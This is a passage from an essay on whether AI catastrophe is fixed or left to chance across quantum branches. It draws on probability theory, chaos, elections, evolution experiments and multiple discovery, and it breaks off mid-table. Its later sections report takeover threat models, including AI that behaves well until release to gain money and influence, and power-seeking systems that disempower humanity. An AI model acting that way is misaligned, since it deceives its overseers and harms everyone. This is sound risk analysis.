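There is a respectable argument that credence and surviving share must match after all. It starts from the philosopher David Lewis's *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, which describes how a rational person's beliefs should follow the chances in the world. In one of his examples, a coin has an off-centre weight and has landed heads in 86 of 100 tosses, and many copies of it have landed heads about 90% of the time. Despite this evidence, a person is still sure that the chance of heads on the next toss is 50%. Lewis answers that this person's credence in heads should also be 50%, because the earlier tosses matter only as evidence about the chance, and the person is already sure of that.

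Lewis called this rule the Principal Principle:

credence in *A*, given that the chance of *A* is *x* = *x*

Loewer (2004), in *David Lewis's Humean Theory of Objective Chance*, notes that there is little agreement about what chance is, even though quantum mechanics and statistical mechanics both rely on it. The rule that credence should match known chance can be useful even without such agreement. Someone who takes branch weights to be chances, and knows that surviving branches have 20% of the total weight, should have a 20% credence in survival.

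If the share is unknown, the rule applies to each possible value, and the person has to average over them:

credence in success = sum of (credence in each possibility × surviving share if it is true)

The right-hand side is the expected surviving share. So a person whose credence in success is 20% must also have an expected share of 20%, and to that extent the objection is correct. It also counts against Soares's 2024 claim that uncertainty about which way the outcome is determined has little to do with the expected ratio between branches where humanity lives and branches where it dies. If "expected" means an average over everything the person still considers possible, the two are closely connected as long as nobody knows how our own branch turns out.

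But an average need not be close to any of the values that go into it. RussellThor, a commenter under Matolcsi's post, described two possibilities: alignment is almost impossible and the chance of survival is 10⁻²⁰, or it is easy and the chance is about 95%. Someone who finds the two equally likely has a credence in survival of about 47.5%. That is also the expected share of branches that survive, but the actual share is either practically zero or about 95%. Similarly, in Soares's photon example, if there were a one in a billion chance that every photon exceeds the speed limit, and otherwise none did, the expected fraction would be one in a billion, but the actual fraction would be 0 or 1.

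The equality also fails once the person learns how one branch turned out. *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance* illustrates Lewis's own restriction with a reliable crystal ball. A coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but someone who has seen in the ball that it will land heads should be nearly certain that it will. Philosophers call such evidence inadmissible because it gives information about the outcome beyond what the chance gives.

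For someone in a failed branch, the failure has already happened, so their credence that their own branch succeeds should be zero, whatever share of branches survives. The failure is also evidence about sibling branches, because the chance of success with AI is unknown. If the chance were known, as with a fair coin, one result would not be evidence about the others. In RussellThor's example, the failure raises the probability that alignment is almost impossible from 50% to about 95%, and lowers the expected share of sibling branches that succeed from 47.5% to about 4.5%. In the threshold model, that share falls from 50% to 0.56%.

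This matters for the idea of rescue, because only people in failed branches need rescuing. Another commenter in the same thread, avturchin, suggested that, as a first approximation, we use the probability that someone creates aligned AI instead of counting branches. He put that probability at around 10%, give or take a factor of ten, and concluded that survivors would have to give misaligned AIs ten planets for each planet left to humans. That ratio makes sense if a tenth of branches succeed, but the 10% is an average that includes cases where alignment is easy and hardly anyone needs help. In the threshold model, with *s* still at 0.01 and the difficulty spread evenly between 0 and 10, the credence in success is also 10%. After a failure, however, the average share of sibling branches that succeed is about one in 1,600, and in most failures practically none do.

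## How many chance events separate failure from success

Two branches begin to differ when a microscopic event, such as the decay of an atom, happens in only one of them. For one to succeed and the other to fail, that difference must grow until it changes what people do. How far and how quickly such differences grow determines the size of the chance variation in the threshold model.

### From molecules to decisions

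Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, argue that quantum events lie behind all the randomness that people successfully describe with probabilities. They start with billiards. Quantum mechanics does not let a ball have an exact position and an exact speed at the same time, so there is a slight uncertainty about where it will strike the next ball. For an ordinary billiard ball this is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres, much less than the width of a proton. But the angle at which a ball bounces off depends on exactly where the two touch, so every collision enlarges the uncertainty:

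uncertainty after *n* collisions = starting uncertainty × (1 + 2*l* ÷ *r*)ⁿ

Here *r* is the radius of a ball and *l* is the average distance it travels between collisions. If *r* is 2.9 centimetres and *l* is one metre, each collision multiplies the uncertainty by about 70. After eight collisions the uncertainty is as large as the ball's radius, and quantum chance determines which ball it hits next. This takes about 25 collisions for bumper cars and one for molecules in air or water.

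Albrecht and Phillips then trace the toss of a coin back to the water in the human body. Water molecules jostle the proteins that form channels in nerve cells. The number of open channels fluctuates, and as a result the timing of nerve signals varies by about a millisecond. Suppose the hand moves upwards at 5 metres a second and the flick adds another 5. A millisecond's error in the flick then changes the coin's time in the air by half a millisecond, and a similar error in the catch brings the typical total to about 0.7 milliseconds. Their coin is one centimetre across and spins about 640 times a second, so the error comes to

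640 × 0.0007 ≈ 0.45 turns

which they round to half a turn, enough to change heads to tails.

They call this a plausibility argument and admit that they have probably neglected significant factors. Its weakest part is the assumed spin rate. A coin turning 40 times a second, closer to an ordinary toss, would gain or lose only about 0.03 of a turn from the same timing error, so variation in the strength of the flick would have to supply most of the randomness.

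It is also uncertain how often such noise changes a decision. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), an essay by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes how it might. In his example, a photon reaches the brain and disturbs an electron, which slightly alters the paths of a few molecules near one sodium channel. The channel opens, its neuron fires and sets off others, and the person chooses differently. Aaronson treats the plausibility of this chain as an empirical question. He cites the neuroscientist Christof Koch's remark that nobody yet knows how much of the randomness in neurons comes from quantum events and how much from ordinary heat. If Albrecht and Phillips are right, there is no real difference between the two, because the motion of molecules in warm water is itself random for quantum reasons.

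The argument covers only randomness in physical events. It excludes a scientist's uncertainty about which theory is true, and most uncertainty about the difficulty of alignment is of that kind.

### Weather

The atmosphere is a better-understood amplifier than the brain. *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect* explains why the size of the first disturbance may hardly matter. Air moves in eddies of many sizes, and an error in eddies of one size spreads to eddies twice as large in roughly the time that an eddy takes to turn over. Small eddies turn over faster. If each step takes about 0.63 times as long as the next one up, even an endless series of steps takes a limited time:

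1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + 0.63³ + … ≈ 2.7

If the last and slowest step takes two days, an error that starts at any scale, however small, reaches the largest scale in less than six days.

*Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence* (Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues, 2024) suggests that heat alone may be enough to make large eddies unpredictable. For the lowest kilometre of the atmosphere, the paper's measure of the strength of molecular noise is only about 2.6 × 10⁻³⁹, so small that it would normally be ignored. In simulations, the noise nevertheless spread from the smallest eddies to the largest. With the paper's figures, eddies a kilometre wide become unpredictable after about 17 minutes. The simulations used a simplified model with one variable for each size of eddy, because computers cannot simulate such turbulent air in full, and whether real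 fluids behave the same way is still an open question.

Bandak and colleagues also found that the statistics of the flow stayed predictable even when the flow itself did not. Similarly, a microscopic event may determine whether it thunders on a certain day next year without affecting how often it thunders in a century. Part of the dispute about AI is over whether success is more like thunder on a certain day or the frequency of thunder over a century.

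Forecasters have long put the limit of detailed weather prediction at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who used a model in which errors doubled every five days. More recent models suggest a limit of 15 to 17 days outside the tropics and over 20 days within them. Vonich and Hakim took forecasts for 2020 from GraphCast, an AI weather model, and adjusted the starting conditions until the results matched the weather that had actually followed. The adjusted forecasts retained some skill for 33 days.

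That result shows that a good starting point exists, given hindsight, but not that a real disturbance needs a month to change the weather. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that AI weather models lack the butterfly effect, the very rapid growth of very small errors, because their training data leave out small and fast motions. Small errors grew much faster in a version of the AI model Pangu-Weather that advances the weather one hour at a time than in a version that advances it 24 hours at a time, and useful forecasts lasted 2.0 days instead of 9.3.

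For a transition that takes years, the exact limit makes little difference. Even if errors doubled only every five days, with no faster growth at small scales, a disturbance of one part in 10²⁰ would become as large as the weather itself after about 66 doublings, or eleven months. Branches that split today should therefore have different weather within a year, and probably within weeks.

### Births, illness and accidents

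Different weather changes when people travel, whom they meet and when they go to bed, which soon affects who is born. Tens of millions of sperm or more compete to fertilize an egg, each with a different selection of the father's genes, and a delay of a few seconds is probably enough to change which one succeeds. Once daily life has diverged between two branches, nearly every child conceived in one is a different person from their counterpart in the other, as different as two siblings.

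The psychologist Daniel Kahneman pointed out that Hitler, Stalin and Mao each had about an even chance of being born a girl, so the chance that all three would be boys was about one in eight.

New people need decades to gain any influence, but illness and accidents can remove existing people at once. Some cancers begin with a chance mutation, and a road accident may depend on whether someone left home a second earlier or later. Matolcsi thought it hard to argue that an important AI safety researcher has less than a 0.1% chance each year of dying, becoming seriously ill or losing their career to a scandal, even counting only true quantum chance.

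### The 2028 election

In 2024, people on LessWrong discussed whether quantum events would affect the 2028 US presidential election. They imagined a forecaster who knew everything about the world four years before the vote except how later quantum events would turn out, and asked whether this forecaster could be more than 99.9% sure of the winner.

Some participants thought election results were robust to small disturbances. In a system as large as a country, many patterns survive such disturbances, and a perfect forecaster would notice far more of these patterns than human pollsters do. Voters' loyalties rest on years of experience, and people tend to interpret new evidence in favour of what they already believe. One participant compared voters to builders who still put a plank in its proper place in the house after someone has nudged it in the timber pile. If noise did change a few votes,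 the changes should go in both directions and largely cancel. Engineers protect computer chips from radiation in a similar way, by building three copies of a circuit and using the majority output, so that a single stray particle doesn't change the result.

Others replied that noise can push many voters the same way at once, because a storm hits one region and regions have political leanings. In 2000 George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. One participant estimated that two inches of rain on the Florida panhandle would have kept enough voters home in a single Republican county to reduce Bush's lead by 634 votes. Such rain is rare there in early November, and the participant found it on only one of the 140 days checked.

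Candidates can also die. Annual death rates in Canada rise from about 0.5% at age 55 to 3% at 75, and assassins have killed four American presidents. In July 2024 a bullet grazed Donald Trump's ear, and a slightly different breeze might have made the shot fatal.

A sceptic objected that rain matters only in a close election, and the 2028 election might not be close. One participant estimated a 10% chance that it would be close enough to depend on accidents and, if so, a 1% chance that different quantum events would change the winner, for a combined chance of 0.1%. But the 10% partly reflects the participant's uncertainty about the election, not just physical chance. A forecaster who already knew that the election would be a landslide would put the physical chance of an upset much lower.

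In another calculation, the margin has a standard deviation of 76 electoral votes, and quantum chance is assumed to cause a tenth of the variance. The random part then has a standard deviation of 24 votes and the predictable part about 72. Chance overturns a predictable lead of 72 votes in about one election in 740, and a lead of 24 votes in about one in six. Averaged over all possible leads, chance changes the winner about 10% of the time, mostly in close contests.

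People can also add quantum noise deliberately. One participant described a donor who uses a quantum random number generator to pick a bet that pays a thousand to one, and promises any winnings to a campaign. If the money would raise the campaign's chance of victory from 50% to 100%, this donor alone changes the result in 0.05% of branches.

The case for more than 0.1% seems stronger, because that is a low threshold and there are many ways to exceed it. But chance events can change elections unusually easily. Two parties that both want to win keep adjusting their policies and candidates, so neither tends to stay far ahead for long. No comparable process keeps the difficulty of alignment close to what civilization can manage.

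### What 75 coin flips amount to

In the comments under Matolcsi's post, Soares explained that 75 quantum coincidences was roughly the point beyond which survivors could not buy a single star with everything they owned. He did not offer the number as an estimate of the surviving share. His 2022 post *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* uses the same number to measure how sure an AI would have to be that a bargain with humans would gain it nothing before it refused to give them one star system.

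He guessed that if a population comes nowhere near solving alignment, the branches in which those same people survive have a weight far below 2⁻⁷⁵.

Any surviving share corresponds to a number *n* of even coin flips that all have to come up heads:

surviving share = 2⁻ⁿ

The chance that ten coin flips all land the right way is about one in a thousand. For seventy-five flips, it is 2⁻⁷⁵, or about 2.6 in 10²³. If chance variation follows a bell curve, a civilization has the same chance of survival when it falls about 9.9 standard deviations short of the ability that alignment requires. A modest shortfall can make survival this unlikely. If accidents typically shift a civilization's ability by 1%, one that is 10% less capable than alignment requires has a chance of about 2⁻⁷⁵.

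The image of 75 coincidences can mislead because it suggests a single route to success on which every event must go right. Suppose that 75 even-odds events matter but any 60 favourable ones are enough. The share is then about one in 13 million, which is roughly the chance of 24 coin flips all going right, instead of 75. Having several routes to success also increases the share. If a thousand separate sets of 75 coincidences would each lead to success, and they hardly overlap, the share is a thousand times larger, which is equivalent to needing about ten fewer flips to go right.

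Soares suggested, as a very rough rule, that a hopeless civilization would need about as many flips to succeed as it takes to specify an aligned AI, given what its people already know. This would be right if the design itself had to arise by chance. But chance could instead produce a researcher who finds the design, or a delay that gives existing researchers time to find it. Those routes might need far fewer flips, so his rule is better read as an upper limit.

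### One large accident or many small ones

Bell curves arise when many small, independent effects add up. But a single large event can have as much effect as many small ones, and large events are often much more common than a bell curve implies. Most wars kill relatively few people, for example, but the two world wars killed more people than all the other wars of the twentieth century combined.

Statisticians often describe such quantities with a power law, in which the chance of an event falls in proportion to some power of its size. With an exponent of 2, and for *g* of at least 1,

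chance of an accident at least *g* times the typical size = 1 ÷ *g*²

Under the power law, an accident ten times the typical size happens in about one branch in a hundred, while a shift of ten standard deviations under a bell curve happens in fewer than one in 10²³. The table shows how far a civilization can fall short and still survive in a given share of branches. The shortfall is in standard deviations for the bell curve and in multiples of the typical accident size for the power law.

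| Surviving share | Even coin flips | Shortfall, bell curve | Shortfall, power law with exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 2.3 | 10 |
| 1 in a million | 20 | 4.8 | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 30 | 6.0 | about 32,000 |
| 2⁻⁷⁵ | 75 | 9.9 | about 190 billion |

The exponent need not be exactly 2. If it were 4, accidents would still bridge a gap of ten in one of every 10,000 branches. It would have to be about 23 for that share to fall to 2⁻⁷⁵.

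A large accident also has to help, and many would not. A war might delay AI, but it might equally kill the people working on alignment or make governments more reckless. If only one large accident in a thousand moved things towards success, the share for a gap of ten would fall from one in a hundred to one in 100,000, which is still more than 10¹⁷ times as large as 2⁻⁷⁵. A share as low as 2⁻⁷⁵ would require that practically no large accident could rescue the civilization. It would be reasonable to believe this if alignment were so hard that even an extra century of work would not be enough.

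### How far back the branches split

The share of branches that survive depends heavily on the branch point, and Soares's answers changed with it. He called people who can already hear an AI's self-replicating factories coming for them "very, very dead". For people in 2024, he guessed that if Earth is doomed, rescue would take more than 75 flips, but he was unsure, had not considered it in detail and expected that arguments could change his mind. Asked about a start fifty years earlier, he thought 75 flips would very likely be enough, because they could change who was born many times over. He did not know when the last chance to change course would come, but thought it might be weeks, months or years before the end, not decades.

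The birth years of some leading figures show why fifty years makes such a difference. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind was born in 1976, Dario Amodei of Anthropic in 1983 and Sam Altman of OpenAI in 1985. In nearly every branch that split off in 1974, none of them exists, and other people do the research and run whatever AI companies there are.

A simple calculation shows how quickly the share of successful branches could rise if the branches split earlier. Suppose that accidents add up like the steps of a random walk, so their typical total grows with the square root of the time available. Suppose also that a civilization one year from takeover is 9.9 standard deviations short of success, and that the absolute size of this gap is the same whenever the branches split.

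| Time from branch point to takeover | Shortfall in standard deviations | Surviving share | Even coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 34 | about 10⁻²⁵⁶ | 850 |
| 1 year | 9.9 | 2.6 × 10⁻²³ | 75 |
| 5 years | 4.4 | about 1 in 200,000 | 18 |
| 10 years | 3.1 | about 1 in 1,100 | 10 |
| 50 years | 1.4 | about 8% | 4 |

The steep rise does not depend on the starting figure, which is arbitrary. Two people could agree on every fact about this civilization and still give shares that differ by a factor of 10¹⁷ if one considers the last year and the other the last five. In reality the share might rise faster than in the table, since an early accident can set off a chain of others. It might also rise more slowly if something corrects the accidents, as when a rival company takes over the work of one that fails.

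Matolcsi was surprised that anyone could think the outcome so firmly settled five years ahead. He argued that there are many routes to success in that time, and that for failure to be settled, all of them would have to fail in almost every branch. His examples were a nuclear attack on Taiwan and designer babies in El Salvador. The babies would be too young to help within five years, but if the attack delayed AI for a generation, they might grow up in time to work on alignment. A chance event that delays AI thus gives later chance events more time to affect the outcome, which the random-walk calculation leaves out.

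Some invented numbers illustrate what Soares would have to deny. Suppose such a war breaks out in one branch in a hundred, one such war in ten delays AI by twenty years, and one such delay in a hundred leads to success. This route alone then leads to success in one branch in 100,000, which corresponds to about 17 flips. For the share to be below 2⁻⁷⁵, the product of these three numbers would have to be too high by a factor of more than 10¹⁷.

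These numbers could be much too high. A 1% chance of war over Taiwan may mostly reflect ignorance of plans that governments have already settled, rather than real chance. The last number is even less certain, since twenty more years would achieve little if alignment is far beyond present abilities. Still, Soares gave no specific reason to think that every route of this kind is ruled out five years ahead, and without one, a share below 2⁻⁷⁵ is hard to believe.

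Matolcsi's examples are less effective against the broader claim that the outcome is overdetermined. He conceded that the share of branches from today that end in success might be one in a billion, and even one in 100,000 would mean that nearly all of them end in failure.

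## What repeated runs of history show

Nobody can observe other branches, so every figure for the share that survive has to be calculated. But some smaller histories have run more than once from the same or a very similar start, and people can count their outcomes.

### Lenski's bacteria

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from one ancestor, genetically identical except for a harmless marker in half of them. Each day his team moved 1% of each population into a fresh flask, where the bacteria multiplied a hundredfold on a small dose of glucose. Every 500 generations they froze samples that they could later revive. Since all twelve populations lived under the same conditions, any lasting difference between them had to start with chance.

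The twelve populations changed in the same way in most respects. According to *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, a typical population had gained about 70% in fitness after 50,000 generations, and a typical pair of populations differed by only a few percent. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, adds that all twelve evolved larger cells and lost the ability to feed on the sugar ribose, and that at least three genes had changed in every population. But even where the same gene had mutated in several populations, the exact mutation was usually different.

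One population evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, which the others never did. *E. coli* normally cannot take in citrate when oxygen is present, although the flasks contained about twelve times as many molecules of it as of glucose. A researcher had added citrate in 1949 to help penicillin kill bacteria, and later laboratories kept it in the recipe. For more than 30,000 generations no population could use it, even though each had gone through billions of mutations, enough for every ordinary single mutation to have occurred many times.

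In January 2003 one flask turned unusually cloudy. Researchers suspected contamination, so they threw the population away and restarted it in March from a sample frozen at generation 33,000. Three weeks later it was cloudy again, and tests showed that the bacteria were growing on citrate. The first citrate users had appeared by about generation 31,500.

Blount, Borland and Lenski considered two explanations in a 2008 paper. Citrate use might require an extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any population at any time, or it might depend on earlier mutations that this population happened to have collected. They revived bacteria that could not yet use citrate from many points in the population's past and let them evolve again. Citrate use should return equally often from every starting point if it requires only a rare mutation, but more often from later starting points if it depends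 on earlier mutations.

In the first experiment, the researchers grew 72 populations in flasks for about 3,700 generations. In the other two, they spread very large numbers of cells on plates where citrate was the main food and waited for colonies to appear, for 59 days in the second experiment and 45 in the third. The table shows how many runs produced cells that could grow on citrate.

| Generation at which the run started | Flasks | Plates, second experiment | Plates, third experiment |
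|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15,000 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 800 |
| 20,000 to 29,000 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 120 | 4 of 1,000 |
| 30,000 to 32,500 | 4 of 36 | 5 of 180 | 4 of 1,000 |

The third experiment is weak evidence by itself, partly because two of its eight successes came from generation 20,000 bacteria. But the three experiments together favour late starts so strongly that chance alone would produce such a result less than once in 10,000 times. Something that happened by generation 20,000 had made citrate use easier to evolve. It was still unlikely, since 32 of the 36 flask populations with the latest starts did not evolve it in the time they had.

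*Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) examined why citrate use took so long to evolve. According to the summary in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018), citrate use would have slightly helped even the ancestor. But in the early generations, other mutations improved growth on glucose so much that a rare citrate user could not have kept up. Those mutations then made citrate use harmful. A weak citrate user could survive long enough to improve only after further mutations, and once the large gains on glucose had run out.

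Some biologists deny that the history mattered. In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, Minnich and Hovde (2025) report obtaining citrate users within 12 to 100 generations by making citrate the only carbon source. When they kept the glucose but moved the bacteria once a week instead of once a day, citrate users appeared after one or two transfers. They used a different strain, K-12, which has a working version of a gene that is broken in Lenski's strain. They argue that if Lenski had chosen K-12, all twelve flasks would probably have gained the ability quickly.

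Minnich and Hovde may well be right about that, but it doesn't explain why late starts did better than early ones in the reruns. Their own estimate is also hard to reconcile with the other eleven populations. They put the chance of the two necessary mutations at about one in 10¹⁴ cells, roughly the number of cells that the successful population had produced by generation 33,000. If it were only a matter of waiting, each population should have produced about two such cells by generation 65,000, and the chance that at most one of the twelve would have any is about three in a billion. Minnich and Hovde do show that the outcome was contingent only under Lenski's conditions, since it became routine with another strain and a longer wait between transfers.

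Blount and colleagues also surveyed 51 evolution experiments on 17 species. Populations under the same conditions usually changed in the same general direction and differed more in their genes than in their overall performance. In one experiment, researchers took bacteria from each of Lenski's populations after 2,000 generations on glucose and gave them a different sugar, maltose. At first some populations grew much better on it than others, but after 1,000 generations natural selection had removed most of the difference, much as it corrects an uneven sex ratio.

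Such correction has limits. Blount and colleagues found that populations were less likely to become alike again the longer they had been apart and the more their earlier environments had differed. *Historical effects during experimental evolution* (2025) found that a lineage's earliest adaptations had lasting effects even when its whole history covered only hundreds of generations.

### Hit songs

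In 2006 Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, did something similar with pop music. On their website, 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero.

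The researchers judged a song's quality by how well it did among the visitors who chose without seeing any counts. In all eight worlds, the popular songs were further ahead of the rest than they were among these visitors, but which songs were popular differed from world to world. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

Duncan Watts reported in a 2007 *New York Times* article that the song "Lockdown" ranked 26th of the 48 for quality, but came first in one world and 40th in another. He also reported that a song among the five best had only about an even chance of finishing among the five most popular.

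A second version of the experiment listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over the page. This made success more unequal and harder to predict. Each download made the next one more likely, so early accidents grew instead of cancelling out. A calculation that treats people's choices as independent will therefore underestimate chance variation wherever people copy one another. Researchers and investors in AI also watch what others do, and an approach that gets an early lead can attract most of the people and money.

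A later study, *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested how far false information could change the result. In an experiment with 12,207 participants, the researchers inverted the popularity ranking and showed it to new visitors. For most songs, the false popularity became real. Quality corrected the false ranking slowly and mainly for the very best songs, which recovered in the long run.

Salganik and colleagues warned that their website was unlike a real market. It had few songs and no advertising or critics, and visitors could take part only once and could not discuss the music. The researchers expected social influence to be stronger outside the experiment. On the other hand, choosing an inferior song does no harm and nothing forces a listener to give it up, whereas people choosing between ways of building a power station can find out that one of them fails.

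### Assassins who hit and assassins who missed

*Hit or Miss?* (2009), by the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, uses assassination attempts as a substitute for rerunning a country's politics. It covers 298 attempts on national leaders since 1875, of which 59 succeeded. Countries where someone tries to kill the leader differ from other countries, often because they are already in trouble. But once an assassin has fired a shot or set off an explosive, whether the leader dies is largely luck. Jones and Olken therefore left out plots that never got that far and compared countries where the leader died with countries where the leader survived.

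One of their examples is the bomb that a carpenter, Georg Elser, hid in a Munich beer hall in November 1939. Hitler spoke there but left early, because fog had ruled out flying back to Berlin and he had to catch a train. The bomb went off 13 minutes after he had gone.

A country was 13 percentage points more likely to become a democracy by the following year if its autocrat died than if the autocrat survived, and the difference lasted. The death of a democratic leader had no such effect. Democracies follow established rules for replacing a leader who dies, whereas an autocracy may depend on one person to hold it together.

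The results on war were less clear. A successful assassination tended to intensify small conflicts, and there was some evidence that it ended large ones sooner. Looking only at the net effect on war might have hidden both effects, since they partly cancel out.

This study is the best evidence that a tiny physical difference can change something as basic as a country's form of government, but the evidence is modest. Most autocracies that lost their leader to an assassin did not become democracies within a year, and 59 deaths is a small sample to divide by regime type and level of conflict. Because the comparison covers only sudden deaths, it also doesn't show what would have happened if the same leaders had lived but chosen differently.

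### Discoveries made more than once

In technology, the closest thing to a rerun of history is two people making the same discovery independently. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), by William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 such cases. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the patent office on the same day in 1876. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that once a culture has the necessary parts, someone will probably put them together, regardless of who is alive.

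The sociologist Robert Merton went further in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), arguing that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 multiple discoveries, 179 of them made twice and 51 made three times. Merton thought many discoveries appear to have a single author only because others working on them gave up when they saw the result in print. He still thought great scientists were important. Lord Kelvin, for example, had a part in at least 32 multiple discoveries, so it would have taken many lesser scientists to replace him.

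The trouble with such lists is that they contain only discoveries that somebody made. If a culture had everything it needed for an invention and nobody thought of it, there is nothing to put on the list. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed how much this matters in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He imagined a thousand blindfolded men each reaching for one of a thousand apples at random. The number of apples that *k* men reach for is then about

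1,000 × e⁻¹ ÷ *k*!

This gives 184 apples touched by two men, 61 by three and 15 by four. Merton counted 179 discoveries made by two people, 51 by three and 17 by four. The formula also gives 368 apples that nobody touches. The number of multiple discoveries is therefore close to what one would expect if chance decided who found what and more than a third of the discoveries within reach went unmade.

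The fit doesn't prove that discovery works like this, since Merton's list was incomplete. The missed apples also don't stay on the tree for ever. If the thousand men reach again, only about 135 remain, and after a third round about 50. So a discovery can be almost certain in the long run while its date depends on luck. Gregor Mendel published the basic laws of heredity in 1866, and few people noticed. In 1900 three botanists reported the same laws within a few months of one another. Genetics would probably have emerged anyway, but it could have started a generation earlier.

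### Whether alignment is like any of these

In these cases, broad features tend to recur while particular winners and dates vary. All twelve populations became fitter, but through different mutations. Every world in the music experiment had a few big hits, but the hits differed from world to world. The assassinations fit this pattern less well, because democracy is a broad feature and in some countries it seems to have depended on a bullet's path. Citrate use doesn't fit either, because it was the largest change in the evolution experiment and only one of the twelve populations evolved it.

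Gains in fitness and the use of citrate evolved in the same bacteria in the same flasks, so comparing them may help us understand AI. Almost any improvement in growth on glucose helped the bacteria immediately, and many were possible, so every population evolved some. Citrate use required several steps, and the early ones gave no advantage in using citrate. Progress in AI capabilities is like the gains in fitness, because each advance attracts customers and money before the next one exists. Alignment would be like them too if every improvement in it also made systems more useful, and if the methods that work on today's systems kept working on much stronger ones. It would be more like citrate use if it depended on years of preparation that nobody rewards at the time. A civilization could then fail to solve alignment in most runs of history even though it was capable of solving it.

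The other difference is that nearly everything that recurred had time to do so. The maltose populations needed 1,000 generations to become alike, the best songs needed many more visitors to recover from a false ranking, and biologists took 34 years to rediscover Mendel's laws. A takeover by misaligned AI would be permanent, so even a solution that was bound to come eventually could come too late. The timing of events is also among the things that vary most from run to run.

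That alone does not make the outcome contingent. Suppose that in an average branch the solution would arrive ten years after dangerous AI, and that each date varies independently between branches by a typical *s* years, following a bell curve. The solution comes first in a share of branches equal to

Φ(−10 ÷ (√2 × *s*))

where Φ is the same function as in the threshold model. If *s* is five years, about 8% of branches succeed. If it is two years, only about one in 5,000 does, and failure is overdetermined although neither date is fixed.

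The two dates are unlikely to be independent, however. A war that stops chip production delays dangerous AI, but it also takes away the systems that alignment researchers experiment on. A breakthrough in training may bring both dates forward. Accidents that move the two dates together don't change their order. If *s* is five years and the dates have a correlation of 0.75, the share falls from 8% to about 0.2%. An accident is most likely to change the outcome if it affects only one date, for example by delaying the companies that build the strongest systems while alignment research continues elsewhere.

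## The argument that technical difficulty settles the outcome

The difficulty of alignment, like that of curing cancer, is not something anyone decides. Alignment could be anything from a routine engineering job to a problem that no civilization like ours could solve in time. Accidents and decisions change humanity's efforts by much less than that range of difficulty. As in the threshold model, those efforts will then usually be either more than enough or far too little, which would support Soares's guess that the outcome is already settled.

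The argument works only if the technical difficulty is fixed and its plausible range is wide compared with how much humanity's efforts could vary.

### Whether the difficulty is fixed

The facts about a given training method are the same however history unfolds, but people choose which methods to use and what kind of AI to build. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* recounts that leading researchers were still debating in 2019 whether AI could ever learn human values. The dominant approach at the time was trial and error in simulated worlds. AlphaGo Zero, for instance, mastered Go by playing millions of games against itself, which taught it nothing about people. Companies have since built their strongest systems on pretraining, in which a network learns to predict vast amounts of human writing. It picks up a good deal about what people value before anyone tries to align it.

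If this makes alignment easier, a civilization that reached powerful AI through games and simulations would have faced a harder problem than ours. The difficulty may therefore differ between branches that split in 1990, but it should differ much less between branches that split today, because nearly all of them inherit the same language models and the factories, staff and habits built around them.

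Companies can still make the problem harder through the training they choose to do. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025), who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in alignment methods, worries most about training AIs on long real-world tasks, such as running a business. These tasks reward an AI for gathering money and influence. An AI that comes to want such things for its own ends has a reason to behave well until its makers release it. Early in 2024, Hubinger put the chance of catastrophe from this source at 20–25%. Almost two years later, he still found it the most concerning possibility, although companies had so far done little training of this kind.

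### Many obstacles or many safeguards

Pessimists think success is far out of reach because there are many separate obstacles, any one of which is enough to cause failure. Soares made this argument in July 2022 in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, posted under his username So8res, and put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can.

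Soares argues that a leading organization must have enough time to align its system, which probably requires a lead of several years or restraint from all its rivals. Researchers must foresee every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and must do much of the work without a real AGI to study. The organization must also be able to tell a real solution from a fake one under great pressure, and its staff must not leak the technology. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that anything like current methods will produce AIs with a complicated mix of strange drives, and that these AIs would most prefer a future without people. They compare the task to launching a space probe, which engineers cannot bring back for repairs.

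An argument of this kind is called disjunctive, because any one of several failures leads to catastrophe. A conjunctive argument says that catastrophe requires several conditions together. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave the best-known argument of this second kind. He estimated the chance that each of six conditions would hold by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones did:

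| Condition | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| People can afford to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands the uses of power | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive | 40% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| They go on to disempower nearly all of humanity permanently | 40% |
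| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

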